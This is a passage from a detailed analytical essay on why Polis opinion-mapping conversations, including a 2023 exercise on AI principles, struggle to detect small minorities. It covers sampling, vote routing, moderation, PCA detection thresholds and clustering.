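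Finding the extra people can also be expensive. A recruiter who contacts people at random must screen about 100 to find one member of a 1% group, so finding 200 would take around 20,000 interviews. Pew Research Center reduces the work by sampling more heavily in neighbourhoods where many members live, then weighting the results to correct for this.

Polis normally treats each participant as one point on the opinion map, so 200 members of a minority influence the map and the clusters four times as much as 50 would. Giving each of them less weight before clustering would remove most of that advantage. A convener could instead find the groups first and apply the weights only when estimating each group's agreement. That order seems better if the aim is to notice the minority, though the map would not show opinion in its true proportions.

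### Minorities that nobody has named

The main objection to oversampling in Polis is that someone has to decide which groups to oversample before the conversation begins, whereas Polis is supposed to identify groups from the votes. A convener can oversample only the minorities they already know matter, and they have less need of Polis to find those.

Survey researchers have the same problem. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys*, published by Statistics Canada, describes oversampling as a major challenge when nobody can identify a group's members in advance. *Booster samples of marginal groups vs separate focussed studies* warns that oversampling in selected areas does not work for hidden groups, when nothing known beforehand predicts where the members are. Opinion minorities will often be hidden in this sense, since there is no register of, for example, people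 who think a chatbot should never imitate a human.

Oversampling by demographic group helps to the extent that opinions correlate with demographics. Suppose 5% of the population hold some view, including 20% of people in one easily identified tenth of the population and about 3.3% of everyone else. If the convener triples that tenth's share of a 1,000-person sample to 30%, the expected number of people with the view rises from 50 to about 83. Recruiting people specifically because they hold the view could raise the number much more.

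Recruiting in two rounds would come closer to that. The convener could run a first conversation, look for an unusual pattern of votes, and then use a few of the statements that best distinguish it as screening questions to find more people who vote that way. The second round could show whether the pattern was real or a chance result among a few participants. But the first round has to include enough of the minority for anyone to notice it, and 300 people would usually include fewer than five members of a 1% minority.

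Targeted recruitment through community organisations is cheaper, and Anthropic considered a version of it for the 2023 exercise. But organisations know their own members best, so people with few ties to others in their group tend to be missing. Pew Research Center also notes that members recruited through a church will tend towards that church's position. In Polis, such recruits could make a minority look more united and more distinct than it is.

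Commercial lists have similar gaps. When the Center surveyed Asian Americans in 2022 and 2023, 24% of those it found through surname lists were born in the United States, compared with 31% of those it found by random sampling and 30% of all Asian Americans.

Offering to pay members of a named minority also attracts people who pretend to belong to it. For *Fraud in Online Surveys*, Bell and Gift (2023) hired a well-known research company to survey army veterans and concluded that over 81% of the respondents had probably misrepresented their credentials. When the real group is small, even a low rate of false claims can inflate its count substantially. If a sample of 1,000 people includes a 5% minority, and 2% of the other 950 falsely claim to belong to it, the convener will count 69 members, of whom 19 are impostors.

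A convener can also hold a separate conversation for a minority. With 300 randomly selected members of the minority, the margin of error would be about 6 points. Polis could also show where participants disagree with one another, and they could write statements in their own words without competing with everyone else's for attention.

A separate conversation still requires somebody to name the minority, and it can't show which of the minority's views the rest of the public shares, because nobody else has voted in it. To find out, the convener could use the minority's most popular statements as seeds in the main conversation. Everyone there would then see the minority's concerns even if only 10 of its members took part, although those 10 would still have little effect on the result.

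## How many minority votes each statement receives

A random sample of 1,000 people includes about 50 members of a 5% minority, but far fewer of them will vote on any one statement. In the 2023 exercise on AI principles, participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. That is an average of at most 139 votes per statement, and fewer if the total includes votes on statements that the conveners later removed. A 5% minority would cast about seven of the 139 votes, and a 1% minority one or two.

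### Votes per statement

The number of minority votes also varies by chance from statement to statement. A 5% minority would cast fewer than five votes on about one statement in six. A 1% minority would cast none on about a quarter of the 275 statements, or nearly 70.

The margin of error for a statement depends on its 139 votes, not on the 1,002 participants. When opinion is evenly split, the margin is about ±8 percentage points, compared with ±3 if every participant had voted. For the minority's seven votes, it is about ±37 points, which is too wide to be useful.

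Most Polis conversations collect fewer votes per statement than this. The median in Gelauff's collection was 79 votes per statement, and a 5% minority would cast about four of them.

Recruiting more people doesn't necessarily give each statement more minority votes, because they also write more statements. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, found that the number of statements in 18 Polis datasets tends to grow in proportion to the number of participants, averaging about 0.4 per participant. If each person votes 34 times, each statement gets an average of 85 votes whether 300 people take part or 3,000. A larger sample gives a minority more votes per statement only if the convener keeps the number of statements from growing as fast as the number of participants.

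Polis finds groups by comparing people's votes, so the number of statements that two people have both voted on also matters. If two participants each vote on 34 of 275 statements at random, they will have about four in common (34 × 34 / 275). Suppose a very distinctive minority differs from everyone else on 30 of the 275 statements. Each member would vote on three or four of those 30, and two members would both vote on an average of only 0.46 of them (30 × (34/275)²).

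Totals for each statement cannot make up for this. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that uses rankings instead of agree/disagree votes. In one population, all six possible rankings of three options are equally common. In another, half the people rank the options in one order and half in the reverse order. Every comparison between two options splits 50:50 in both populations, so these results alone would not show that the second population consists of two opposed camps. Detecting the camps requires asking the same people about all three options.

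### How Polis chooses the next statement

So far the arithmetic has assumed an even spread of votes, but routing favours some statements over others. Besides newness and usefulness for placing people on the opinion map, the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* lists how likely a statement is to foster consensus and how often people pass on it. Small and colleagues published the formula, and Gelauff found the same one in the source code:

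priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes the statement has received, including A agreements and P passes.

| Factor | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| a = (A + 1)/(S + 2) | Estimated share of voters who agree | Falls towards 0 if nobody agrees |
| 1 − p, where p = (P + 1)/(S + 2) | Estimated share who do not pass | Falls towards 0 if everybody passes |
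| 1 + E | E is the distance from the centre of the opinion map to an imaginary person whose only vote was to agree with this statement | Higher for statements that separate people on the map |
| 1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5) | Newness | 9 with no votes, 5 after five votes, 3 after ten, 2 after fifteen |

The probability that a participant sees a particular statement next is that statement's priority divided by the total priority of all the statements the participant has not yet voted on.

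The formula strongly favours statements that people agree with. Suppose two statements have the same value of E and ten votes each. All ten voters agreed with the first statement and all ten disagreed with the second. The estimated shares agreeing are 11/12 and 1/12, a ratio of 11 to 1, so the ratio of priorities is 121 to 1 after squaring. With 30 votes each, it is 961 to 1.

Few real statements are that lopsided, but a minority's statement can come close. If 5% of voters support one statement and 80% support another, and each has 40 votes with no passes, they have 2 and 32 agreements. Their estimated shares are then 3/42 and 33/42, so the more popular statement is again 121 times as likely to appear next. To cancel this, the factor 1 + E would have to be 11 times as large for the minority's statement as for the popular one.

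The bonus for newness gives every statement some early votes, but few of these will come from the minority. There is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that the first ten voters include no member of a 5% minority. If all ten disagree, the statement is then about a twelfth as likely to appear as the popular one with 40 votes. Because a statement's priority is the same for every participant, members of the minority who arrive later are no more likely than anyone else to see it.

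Passes lower a statement's priority even more than disagreements do, because they reduce both the estimated share agreeing and the estimated share not passing. A statement whose first five voters all pass has 1/36 of the priority of one whose first five voters all disagree. This could easily happen to a statement about screen readers, which most people have never used. The Computational Democracy Project mentions an active discussion about a similar problem, where people may pass on expert opinions because of the technical language.

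The tilt toward popular statements does less harm when a minority stands out by rejecting one of them, because that statement gets plenty of votes, including the minority's disagreements. Polis therefore tends to collect better information about which popular ideas a minority dislikes than about what the minority would like instead, and a convener choosing principles needs both.

Any accepted statement can appear to any participant at any time, because a statement's priority never reaches zero. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* says this is meant "to ensure an even spread of votes", but a 121-to-1 ratio between priorities makes the spread uneven.

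Gelauff's data suggest that the tilt may be mild in practice. In those data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. If the tilt kept many unpopular statements from collecting votes, that share should be much higher among statements with many votes, but it rises only from 80.2% of statements with at least one vote to 83.6% of those with at least fifty. This evidence is weak, because the data include many conversations in which participants voted on nearly everything and the order of statements hardly mattered.

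Polis has also run for long periods without the tilt. Every statement had the same chance of appearing before January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. The 2023 exercise fell between these periods, so the tilt presumably applied, although the team used a modified version of Polis. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment that could show how the tilt affects the balance of agreement, but has not yet done this analysis.

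### Lost participants, late statements and moderation

Polis excludes people who cast fewer than seven votes, unless they have voted on every available statement. This rule could exclude about a quarter of Gelauff's participants. They cast under 3% of all votes, but excluding them could reduce the 50 members of a 5% minority to 37 or 38. The loss would be larger if minority members stopped voting sooner than other people, perhaps because the first few statements weren't relevant to them.

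The order in which people arrive matters more. Small and colleagues note that early participants see later statements only if they return, and few do. Suppose one of the ten members of a 1% minority writes a statement. On average, four or five of the other nine will already have left. If each of the rest votes on an eighth of the statements, the new statement will get about half a vote from them, plus the author's own.

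Even the author's vote may be wrong, since Polis records authors as agreeing with what they write. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict how they would have voted on their own statements, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the 6,980 statements with a usable score. Perhaps some authors were being sarcastic or wanted to see how others would react. The method is rough, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, one wrong vote matters when a minority casts only two or three on a statement.

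Conveners then reject many of the statements. In open-ended conversations, where participants can keep adding statements, they rejected 45% of all those submitted. In conversations with a short list that people could finish, they rejected 48%. A few large conversations raise these figures, and in the median conversation of each type the rates were 30% and 14%. Conveners never decided on another 16% to 18% of statements, which other participants don't see under strict moderation. Overall, other participants saw fewer than half of the submitted statements.

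Judging by Gelauff's data, conveners seem to remove mostly statements that people find unclear or irrelevant, which is less worrying than if they mainly removed unpopular opinions. The data include 1,212 statements that received at least ten votes from people other than the author before the convener rejected them. Compared with other statements in the same conversation with the same number of votes, these drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement. Most of that difference came from passes, which were 6.7 points higher. Disagreement was only 2.6 points higher, which could be chance.

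This is only partly reassuring. The 1,212 statements are a small fraction of the nearly 17,000 that conveners rejected. Statements rejected before participants saw them have no votes, so what participants would have thought of them is unknown. A pass can also mean that the voter knows nothing about the subject, and many people might pass on a minority's particular concern for that reason.

The Computational Democracy Project also says that conveners cannot restore a rejected statement. They can only paste its text back in as a new seed, which starts with no votes. Conveners must do the same to correct a statement's wording, because Polis has no way to edit statements.

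But moderation also increases the number of votes each remaining statement receives. If the conveners of the 2023 exercise had kept all 1,127 statements, the same 38,252 votes would have averaged 34 per statement, and a 5% minority would have cast fewer than two of those 34.

### Short lists and long lists

If a long list would leave too few votes on each statement, a convener can use a short one. In Gelauff's conversations with a short, completable list, the median participant got through 93% of it, compared with 15% in open-ended conversations, and about a third voted on everything they could. Participants with a short list also cast slightly more votes in their first visit, a median of 33 compared with 27, and spent the same amount of time voting. Gelauff thinks people may try harder when they can see the end of the list, but the data cannot show that the list's length caused the difference.

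The table compares lists of different lengths when 1,000 people cast 34 votes each, spread evenly over the statements. The median short list in Gelauff's data had 85 statements.

| Statements | Votes per statement | From a 5% minority | From a 1% minority | Statements two people have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 850 | 43 | 9 | 29 |
| 85 | 400 | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| 275 | 124 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 1,127 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

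With 40 statements, nearly every member of the minority votes on nearly all of them. Routing also matters much less, since a participant who finishes the list sees every statement whatever its priority.

The drawback is that a short list has less room for a minority's own statements. Conveners accepted an average of 38 statements from participants in conversations with short lists and 193 in open-ended ones. If a 5% minority wrote 5% of these, it would have about two statements on a short list and ten on a long one. A 1% minority would usually have none on a short list. The other statements would come from the convener and the rest of the public, and the minority might vote like everyone else on all of them, in which case its votes would not set it apart, however many its members cast.

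A convener could try to get the benefits of both by closing the list partway through and inviting everyone back to vote on the rest, as the Computational Democracy Project suggests. But so few people return that most of the first participants would never see the final list. The convener would probably do better to recruit new people for the second stage and deliberately keep some statements that only a few people supported.

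Polis also lets conveners add statements about the participants themselves, such as "I currently own a cat". These have a fixed priority of 49, compared with about 5 for a new ordinary statement near the centre of the map, so most people will see them early. A convener could use one to identify participants from a known minority and see how they voted on the other statements. Polis ignores such statements when it forms opinion groups, so they would not help it detect the minority.

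### Choosing better questions

Another approach keeps a long list but chooses more carefully which statements each person sees. Grossi calls this an open computational problem. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* proposes showing new participants the statements that look promising based on earlier votes.

Lindeboom and colleagues developed a method that could be particularly useful to minorities. It is designed to choose a small set of statements, such as eight, so that as many participants as possible approve of at least one. The software has randomly chosen people vote on batches of 20 statements, always including those already selected. It then adds the statement with the most support among people who approve of none of the statements selected so far. A statement with 5% support can be selected if its supporters like nothing else in the set, whereas in Polis the same low support would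 make it less likely to appear.

In tests on the 18 Polis datasets, the method reached 85% to 95% of its complete-vote score with one batch of 20 statements per participant. When 10% of the answers were wrong, that fell to between 70% and 80%. The researchers had to fill in missing votes artificially to run these tests, so the results may differ with real participants.

With complete votes, about 80% of participants approved of at least one chosen statement. Reaching only 85% to 95% of that share would leave out another 4% to 12% of participants, who could include an entire 5% minority.

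*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing both the questions and the respondents. A language model estimates which question would reduce uncertainty the most. A second model, which links people through their demographic characteristics and previous answers, picks a varied set of people to ask and predicts how everyone else would answer. The researchers tested the method on existing surveys by predicting answers to questions it had not asked. On a large American election survey, with 10% of respondents answering in each round, the method was 17.1% more accurate than the best alternative after one round and 12.6% more accurate after four.

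Overall accuracy can hide poor results for unusual people. Ding and colleagues looked separately at the respondents who were hardest to predict, meaning those for whom the model's predictions improved most when it had their real answers. In one comparison, when 10% of people answered in each round, the model predicted 49% of answers correctly overall but only 32% for the hardest 5% of people. When half the people answered in each round, overall accuracy barely changed, at 51%, but accuracy for the hardest 5% rose to 56%. If members of a minority are hard to predict, there is no good substitute for asking them. The method also treats its predictions as real answers when it chooses later questions, so Grossi's objection to attributing views to people who never expressed them applies here.

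A simpler option is to ask fewer people to cast more votes each. Ouaguenouni and colleagues find a similar trade-off for rankings, where easy tasks suit large crowds and harder ones suit small groups willing to do more. In Polis, 340 people casting 100 votes each would produce the same 34,000 votes as 1,000 people casting 34. A 5% minority would still cast about six votes per statement, but any two participants would have voted on about 36 of the same 275 statements instead of four, which would make it much easier to see who votes alike. However, the sample would include only 17 members of that minority instead of 50, and only three or four members of a 1% minority. Three quarters of Gelauff's participants cast 63 votes or fewer in their first visit, so volunteers would rarely reach 100, and the convener would probably have to pay people to keep going.

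## When a minority becomes visible on the opinion map

A group of fifty people can vote on many statements in a Polis conversation and still not stand out on the opinion map. The map has only two dimensions, which Polis chooses to show the largest disagreements among all participants. A minority stands out only if its votes differ enough from other people's, on enough statements, for the difference to be comparable in size to those disagreements and distinguishable from chance.

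### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many columns of numbers in a few. It first subtracts each statement's average vote from the votes on that statement, so that zero means an average vote. It then gives every statement a weight, multiplies each participant's votes by the weights and adds up the results to get that participant's position on an axis.

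For the first axis, PCA picks the weights that spread participants out the most. It measures spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the centre. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise scaling up the weights would increase the variance without limit. Each later axis has the largest variance among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

In the pet conversation with six participants, the first axis has these weights and gives Ana a position of 1.83.

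| Statement | Weight | Ana's vote minus the average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs are more loyal | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Dogs are more social | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Cats require less care | −0.59 | −1.2 | 0.71 |
| Rabbits are undervalued | −0.25 | 0 (no vote) | 0 |
| No pet belongs in a small flat | −0.27 | −0.8 | 0.22 |

Carla is at 1.5 and Ben at 0.7, while Eva, Femi and Dev are at −1.0, −1.1 and −2.0. The axis separates dog people from cat people and accounts for 57% of the variance. PCA has no information about what the statements mean. It gives the first three statements large weights because the same people tend to vote together on them.

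In the Taiwanese conversation about Uber, Small and colleagues report that the first axis held 22% of the variance in votes and the second 6.2%, so the map left out nearly three quarters of it. Much of the missing variance was probably noise from individual quirks that no group shares. But if the 1,238 participants had voted at random on the 98 statements, no axis would have held more than about 1.7%. Other real disagreements could therefore have held between 1.7% and 6.2% of the variance without appearing on the map.

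Grossi points out that PCA minimises the total squared distance between participants and their places on the map, and questions whether a democratic process can justify that goal. A group making up five per cent of participants contributes only a small part of that distance, so PCA can misplace the whole group with little effect on the total. Grossi calls for methods that limit the loss of information while guaranteeing each group some representation.

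Moderation also affects the axes. When a convener rejects a statement that people have already voted on, Polis sets the statement's whole column of votes to zero. Gelauff counted 180,944 votes on statements that conveners later rejected. Real voters cast about 89% of them, and the rest were recorded automatically for the statements' authors. If one of those statements set a minority apart, its votes no longer help place anyone on the map.

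### Why filled-in votes pull people to the centre

Polis replaces a missing vote with the statement's average, and PCA then subtracts that average, which leaves zero. A missing vote therefore adds nothing to a participant's position, so people who cast few votes look like moderates whatever their views. Someone who votes on a random 12% of the statements will end up, on average, 12% as far from the centre as they would if they had voted on all of them.

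To correct for this, Polis multiplies each participant's position by

√(C / Cp)

where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that the participant voted on. With 34 votes on 275 statements, the factor is 2.84, which moves the participant from 12% of the full distance to about 35%. Two people with identical views who cast 10 and 100 votes end up at about 19% and 60%, so much of the pull remains.

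Multiplying by C/Cp without the square root would restore the full distance on average, but it would also magnify the effects of chance. A participant's first seven votes would be scaled up 39 times instead of about six. Small and colleagues tested this version and found that it overcorrected early in a conversation.

Polis's developers describe their correction for missing votes as "somewhat ad hoc". It assumes that a participant who has voted on an eighth of the statements has had the chance to show an eighth of their differences from other people. But Polis tends to show the most divisive statements first, so early votes reveal more than their share of those differences and the correction can be too large.

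Small and colleagues had also found a bug that counted rejected statements as ones the participant had voted on, and they promised to fix it in a later release. If the bug was still there during the 2023 exercise on AI principles, where the conveners cut 1,127 statements to 275, a participant who had voted on 34 statements would have been counted as voting on 886 of the 1,127. The correction factor would then have been 1.13 instead of 2.84, too small to make much difference.

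Polis applies the correction after PCA has chosen the axes, so even a perfect correction would come too late for some minorities. A statement with few votes has little influence on the choice of axes. If 400 of 1,000 people vote on a statement, its column has about 40% of the variance it would have with complete votes, and if only 30 people vote, it has 3%. Polis shows unpopular statements less often, so a statement that matters mostly to a minority is likely to have little influence. People who cast many votes also influence the axes more than people who cast few.

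### How much variance a minority adds

Suppose a minority makes up a share q of the participants. On some statement, its average vote differs from everyone else's by d, on the scale from −1 (disagree) to +1 (agree). The overall average lies between the two, at a distance of (1 − q)d from the minority's average and qd from everyone else's. The variance that this gap creates is

q × (1 − q)²d² + (1 − q) × q²d² = q(1 − q)d²

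Summing over all the statements gives q(1 − q) times the sum of the squared differences. This is the variance beyond the noise along the axis that would best separate the minority from everyone else.

The factor q(1 − q) is largest for an even split and is very small for a small group. The table shows how many statements a group must differ on to add as much variance as an even split does on 20 statements, assuming d is the same for every statement.

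| Group's share | q(1 − q) | Statements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 56 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 105 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 505 |

To produce an equally strong axis, a 5% minority has to differ from the other participants on about five times as many statements as the two halves of an even split differ on. If the main division takes the first axis and participants also split evenly over something else, that second split will usually take the second axis. A 5% minority with a coherent outlook on 60 or 70 statements would then appear only on a third axis, which the map doesn't show. A 1% minority could not differ on enough statements to displace either split, since there are only 275.

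Stronger disagreement helps a great deal because the formula squares the differences. Doubling d cuts the number of statements needed to a quarter.

A minority that takes an extreme position in the main dispute doesn't need its own axis, because it will appear at one end of the first one. The clustering then determines whether Polis treats it as a separate group or as the edge of a larger one.

Geneticists have the same problem when they use PCA to find populations in DNA samples. *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis to Detect and Correct for Population Stratification* gives an example of three populations that are equally different from one another, but that PCA spaces unevenly only because their sample sizes differ. *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* acknowledges that the axes give more weight to differences between populations with large samples, but does not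 consider this a major problem.

McVean was more worried, warning in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* that uneven samples can bias the map in unexpected ways. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* goes further, arguing that the maps are unreliable even with equal samples, except in simulations where all the populations differ symmetrically.

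Giving groups equal weight can change which ones stand out. *Identifying cryptic population structure in multigenerational pedigrees in a Mexican American sample* describes a PCA of families of 22 to 86 members. At first, three of the largest families stood out. After the researchers weighted every family equally, one of those three still did, along with the three smallest. They could do this only because they knew who belonged to which family. Weighting a small family more heavily also magnifies its chance peculiarities, so standing out doesn't prove that it is unusual.

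### The detection threshold

Chance variation can hide a minority even when no other dispute does. PCA chooses the weights that give the largest spread, so its first axis will have an unusually large spread even if everyone votes by tossing a coin. With 1,000 people, 275 statements, complete votes and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the first axis would have a variance of about 2.3.

Random matrix theory, the study of large tables of random numbers, shows how strong a real pattern must be to stand out from noise. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, considered data in which a few directions have extra variance and all the others have a variance of 1. They found that a direction stands out only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(C/N), where C is the number of statements and N is the number of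 participants. For 275 statements and 1,000 participants, this threshold is 1.52, so a minority has to add more than 0.52 to the variance in its direction to become visible.

The change at this value is abrupt. Below it, as tables grow large, the largest variance in the sample approaches what it would be if the minority did not exist. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), the axis itself ends up at right angles to the direction that separates the group, so people's positions on it carry almost no information about who belongs to the minority. Baik and colleagues proved their result for complex numbers and conjectured that the same critical value holds for real ones. Later researchers extended the theory to real-valued data, including data that do not follow a bell curve.

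Missing votes raise the detection threshold. PCA detects a group when the same people deviate together on many pairs of statements. If each vote is present with probability p, both votes in a pair are present with probability p², but the noise on a single statement shrinks only by a factor of p. The minority's pattern therefore shrinks by a factor of p relative to the noise, which makes it about eight times weaker when people vote on an eighth of the statements. *Limiting eigen-structure of spiked sample covariance matrices under missing observations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that missing entries can push a detectable pattern below the threshold, even when they are spread evenly over the table. *Missing-Data-Induced Phase Transitions in Spectral Partial Least Squares* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for a related method.

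Nadakuditi (2013), in *OptShrink*, gives a formula for the threshold with randomly missing entries. Applied to a minority in a vote matrix with a noise variance of 1, it becomes

q(1 − q) × (sum of squared differences) > √(C/N) / p

### A worked case

If 1,000 participants each vote on 34 of 275 statements, p is about 12% and the right-hand side is 0.524 / 0.124, or about 4.24. If a 5% minority differs from everyone else by 1 on each of k statements, the left-hand side is 0.0475 × k. The minority therefore has to differ on about 89 statements, nearly a third of the list, to become visible.

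A difference of 1 is large. It would occur, for example, if the whole minority agreed with a statement on which everyone else split evenly. If the difference were only 0.5, the minority would have to differ on about 357 statements to show up on the map, which is more than there are.

Cheng and colleagues' formula gives the same answer. Differing on 89 statements adds 4.24 to the variance in the minority's direction. Missing votes cut this to 12.4% of its size relative to the noise, or 0.52, which equals Baik and colleagues' threshold. Nadakuditi also tested the missing-data formula on a simulated table with 400 rows and 400 columns. The formula predicted that a pattern of a certain strength would become useless once fewer than 25% of the entries were present, and the simulation closely matched this.

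The next table applies the formula to other conversations, still with a difference of 1 on each statement.

| Conversation | 10% minority | 5% minority | 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 34 votes each, 275 statements | 47 | 89 | Impossible |
| 10,000 people, 34 votes each, 275 statements | 15 | 28 | 135 |
| 340 people, 100 votes each, 275 statements | 27 | 52 | 250 |
| 1,000 people, 34 votes each, 85 statements | 8 | 15 | 74 |
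| 1,000 people, all voting on all 275 statements | 6 | 11 | 53 |

Ten times as many participants reduce the number of statements needed by a factor of only about three, because that number is inversely proportional to the square root of N. Votes per person matter more, since doubling them halves the number of statements needed, while it would take four times as many participants to do the same. So 340 people casting 100 votes each need fewer statements than 1,000 people casting 34 each, although the total number of votes is the same. If participants in the 2023 exercise had cast 38 votes each instead of 34, the number of statements needed for a 5% minority would have fallen from 89 to 80.

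A minority that differed on 30 of 275 statements would already be very distinctive. At 34 votes per person, a 5% minority this distinctive would reach the threshold with about 8,900 participants, and a 1% minority with about 204,000.

Just above the threshold, the minority is still hard to see, but it soon becomes clearer as it differs on more statements. Nadakuditi's formulas imply that a 5% minority that differs on 100 statements would be, on average, 1.3 standard deviations from everyone else on its axis, so the two groups would overlap heavily. The distance is about 2.2 standard deviations at 120 statements and 3 at 150, which is enough for a fairly distinct clump. The minority is only visible this way if its axis is on the map. In the earlier example, where a second dispute splits people evenly on 20 statements, a 5% minority that differs on 89 to 105 statements is detectable in principle,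 but its axis ranks third and Polis discards it.

*Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* found a similarly sharp change in simulated genetic data. With about a million data points, PCA found no evidence of two equal-sized populations when they differed by less than the predicted amount, and overwhelming evidence when they differed by clearly more. But geneticists have much more data than Polis conversations provide. The paper's example of a large study has 1,000 people and 100,000 genetic markers, or 100 million data points, compared with 34,000 votes in a Polis conversation with the same number of people.

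### Where Polis departs from the model

The worked case assumes that noise is independent from vote to vote, that its variance is always 1, that votes are missing at random, and that there is no other disagreement the axes could reflect instead. It also assumes a very large table in which no handful of people or statements dominates the pattern. None of these assumptions holds exactly in Polis.

Assuming a noise variance of 1 is too pessimistic, because that is the largest value possible on this scale and occurs only when people split evenly with no passes. Gelauff's median participant agreed with 61.5% of statements and disagreed with 17.3%. Votes in those proportions have a variance of about 0.6, which would reduce the 89 statements to about 53.

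The assumption about missing votes is too optimistic, because routing and early departures are likely to leave statements that mainly interest a minority with fewer votes than average. The formula also requires a pattern spread over many people, and a 1% minority has only ten members.

Noise is not independent either, because some people, like the bogus respondents in opt-in surveys, agree with almost everything. Suppose 80 of 1,000 participants agree with all 275 statements, while everyone else votes in the proportions Gelauff found. The average vote of these 80 people then differs from everyone else's by about 0.56 on every statement. This adds about 6.3 to the variance, well above the threshold of 4.24, so they could produce an axis on the map even though a real minority of 50 would not.

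*Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* reports that in one medical study, an unexplained axis of genetic variation turned out to be correlated with the laboratory plates that held the samples. A convener who finds an unexpected group on a Polis map should likewise check how its members vote on unrelated statements, when they arrived and how many votes they cast before concluding that they share an outlook.

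The figure of 89 statements is a rough guide. The true number for a conversation like the 2023 exercise could be 50 or well over 100. Even 50 is a lot of statements for a small minority to differ on so strongly, and a group whose members share only one or two positions will fall far short of that.

### Other ways to draw the map

The simplest change would be to use more than two axes to find groups and only two to draw the map. This would help a minority that is above the threshold but whose axis ranks third or fourth. Lee, Zhang and Yang (2017), in *Do two parties represent the US?*, did something similar with American survey answers on 11 issues, looking for two groups in all 11 dimensions and using PCA only to plot them. The groups contained 76% and 24% of the respondents, so the method could find groups of unequal size, but this doesn't show that it could find a group of 5%.

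*Learning Political DNA in the Italian Senate* (2018) compares maps made with 2 and 10 components. It places senators in relation to political groups known in advance, so it doesn't test whether extra components reveal unknown ones.

Extra axes can also create false groups. An axis below the threshold shows mostly noise, and a clustering method that has to divide people into groups will do so even when the differences between them are noise. *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* proposes testing whether the first axis has more variance than chance would produce, then testing the second, and stopping at the first that fails. For Polis, a convener could shuffle each statement's votes at random among the people who voted on it, run PCA again and repeat this many times. Any axis with more variance than the shuffled data produce is worth examining. The shuffling leaves missing votes where they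 were, so it allows for uneven numbers of votes, but it would not screen out people who agree with everything.

Sparse PCA sets most of the weights to zero, so each axis depends on only a few statements. It seems well suited to finding a minority that differs strongly on a few statements. It would be less useful for the minority in the worked case, which differs on a third of all statements.

Another approach is to handle missing votes better. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with missing observations* (2012) notes that PCA is very sensitive to missing data and proposes correcting for the known share of missing entries before the analysis. If every statement had the same number of votes and the same variance, this correction would rescale everything equally and leave the axes unchanged. It should help more when some statements have 400 votes and others 30, although dividing by a small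 share of observed votes also magnifies the noise in statements with few votes. Probabilistic versions of PCA estimate the missing votes and the axes together instead of filling in averages.

Nadakuditi's method shrinks each axis according to how reliable it is, and *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values Under Random Data Contamination* (2017) derives similar rules for noisy data with missing entries. These methods reduce the risk of showing a group that doesn't exist, but they cannot reveal a minority below the threshold. When the data contain only one pattern and it is below the threshold, the best weight for its axis is zero.

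Grossi also objects that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data. Statistical models that estimate each person's probability of agreeing suit such votes better, and political scientists have long used related models to map legislators. *An introduction to random matrix theory* (2017) suggests that anyone using PCA to look for groups in a poll ask some questions as yes-or-no and others on a scale of intensity, then check whether the results are similar. A better model may use the available votes more efficiently, but it can't make up for missing ones.

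Contrastive PCA looks for differences that are large within one group and small within another. *Interactive Dimensionality Reduction for Comparative Analysis* (2021) uses it to look for subgroups in a survey of Californians, with Democrats as the group of interest and Republicans as the background. A convener could use it to search a large opinion group for a minority inside it. But the study first discarded missing values, and in a long Polis conversation almost every participant has some.

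UMAP, a newer technique, links each person to their nearest neighbours and draws a map that keeps neighbours together. Because it focuses on neighbours rather than total variance, a small, tight group can stand out on the map even if PCA would never give it an axis. But true neighbours are hard to identify when two participants have voted on only about four of the same statements. If opinion on those four is evenly split, two unrelated people have a 1 in 16 chance of agreeing on all of them. Among 1,000 participants, each person would match about 60 unrelated people perfectly, which is more than the 50 people in the 5% minority. Filling in missing votes with averages doesn't help, because people with few votes then look alike whatever they think, and UMAP could group them together.

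*Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* (2023) compares UMAP, PCA and two other techniques on American election surveys. It uses them to measure the distance between groups defined in advance, so it is not evidence that UMAP can find a small group that nobody has already identified. A better test would take a real Polis vote matrix, change the votes of 50 randomly chosen people on 30, 60 or 90 statements, and count how often each method identifies those 50 as a group. Running the same methods on shuffled votes would show how often they find a group that isn't there.

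Other methods might not do much better than PCA. *Genetic Classification of Populations Using Supervised Learning* describes a conjecture that the threshold limits every method that has to find groups without being told who belongs to them. Nadakuditi calls it a largely open question whether another kind of algorithm could succeed where PCA fails. A convener who already knows who belongs to a minority doesn't face this limit, because comparing the average votes of two known groups doesn't require searching for an axis.

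## How the software decides how many groups there are

A minority that stands apart on the opinion map becomes an opinion group only if the software places a centre among its members and the map scores better with the extra group than without it. The software places the centres with k-means and chooses the number of groups with a score called the silhouette coefficient.

### K-means, step by step

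K-means needs the number of groups, K, in advance. It picks K starting centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats the assigning and moving until nobody changes group.

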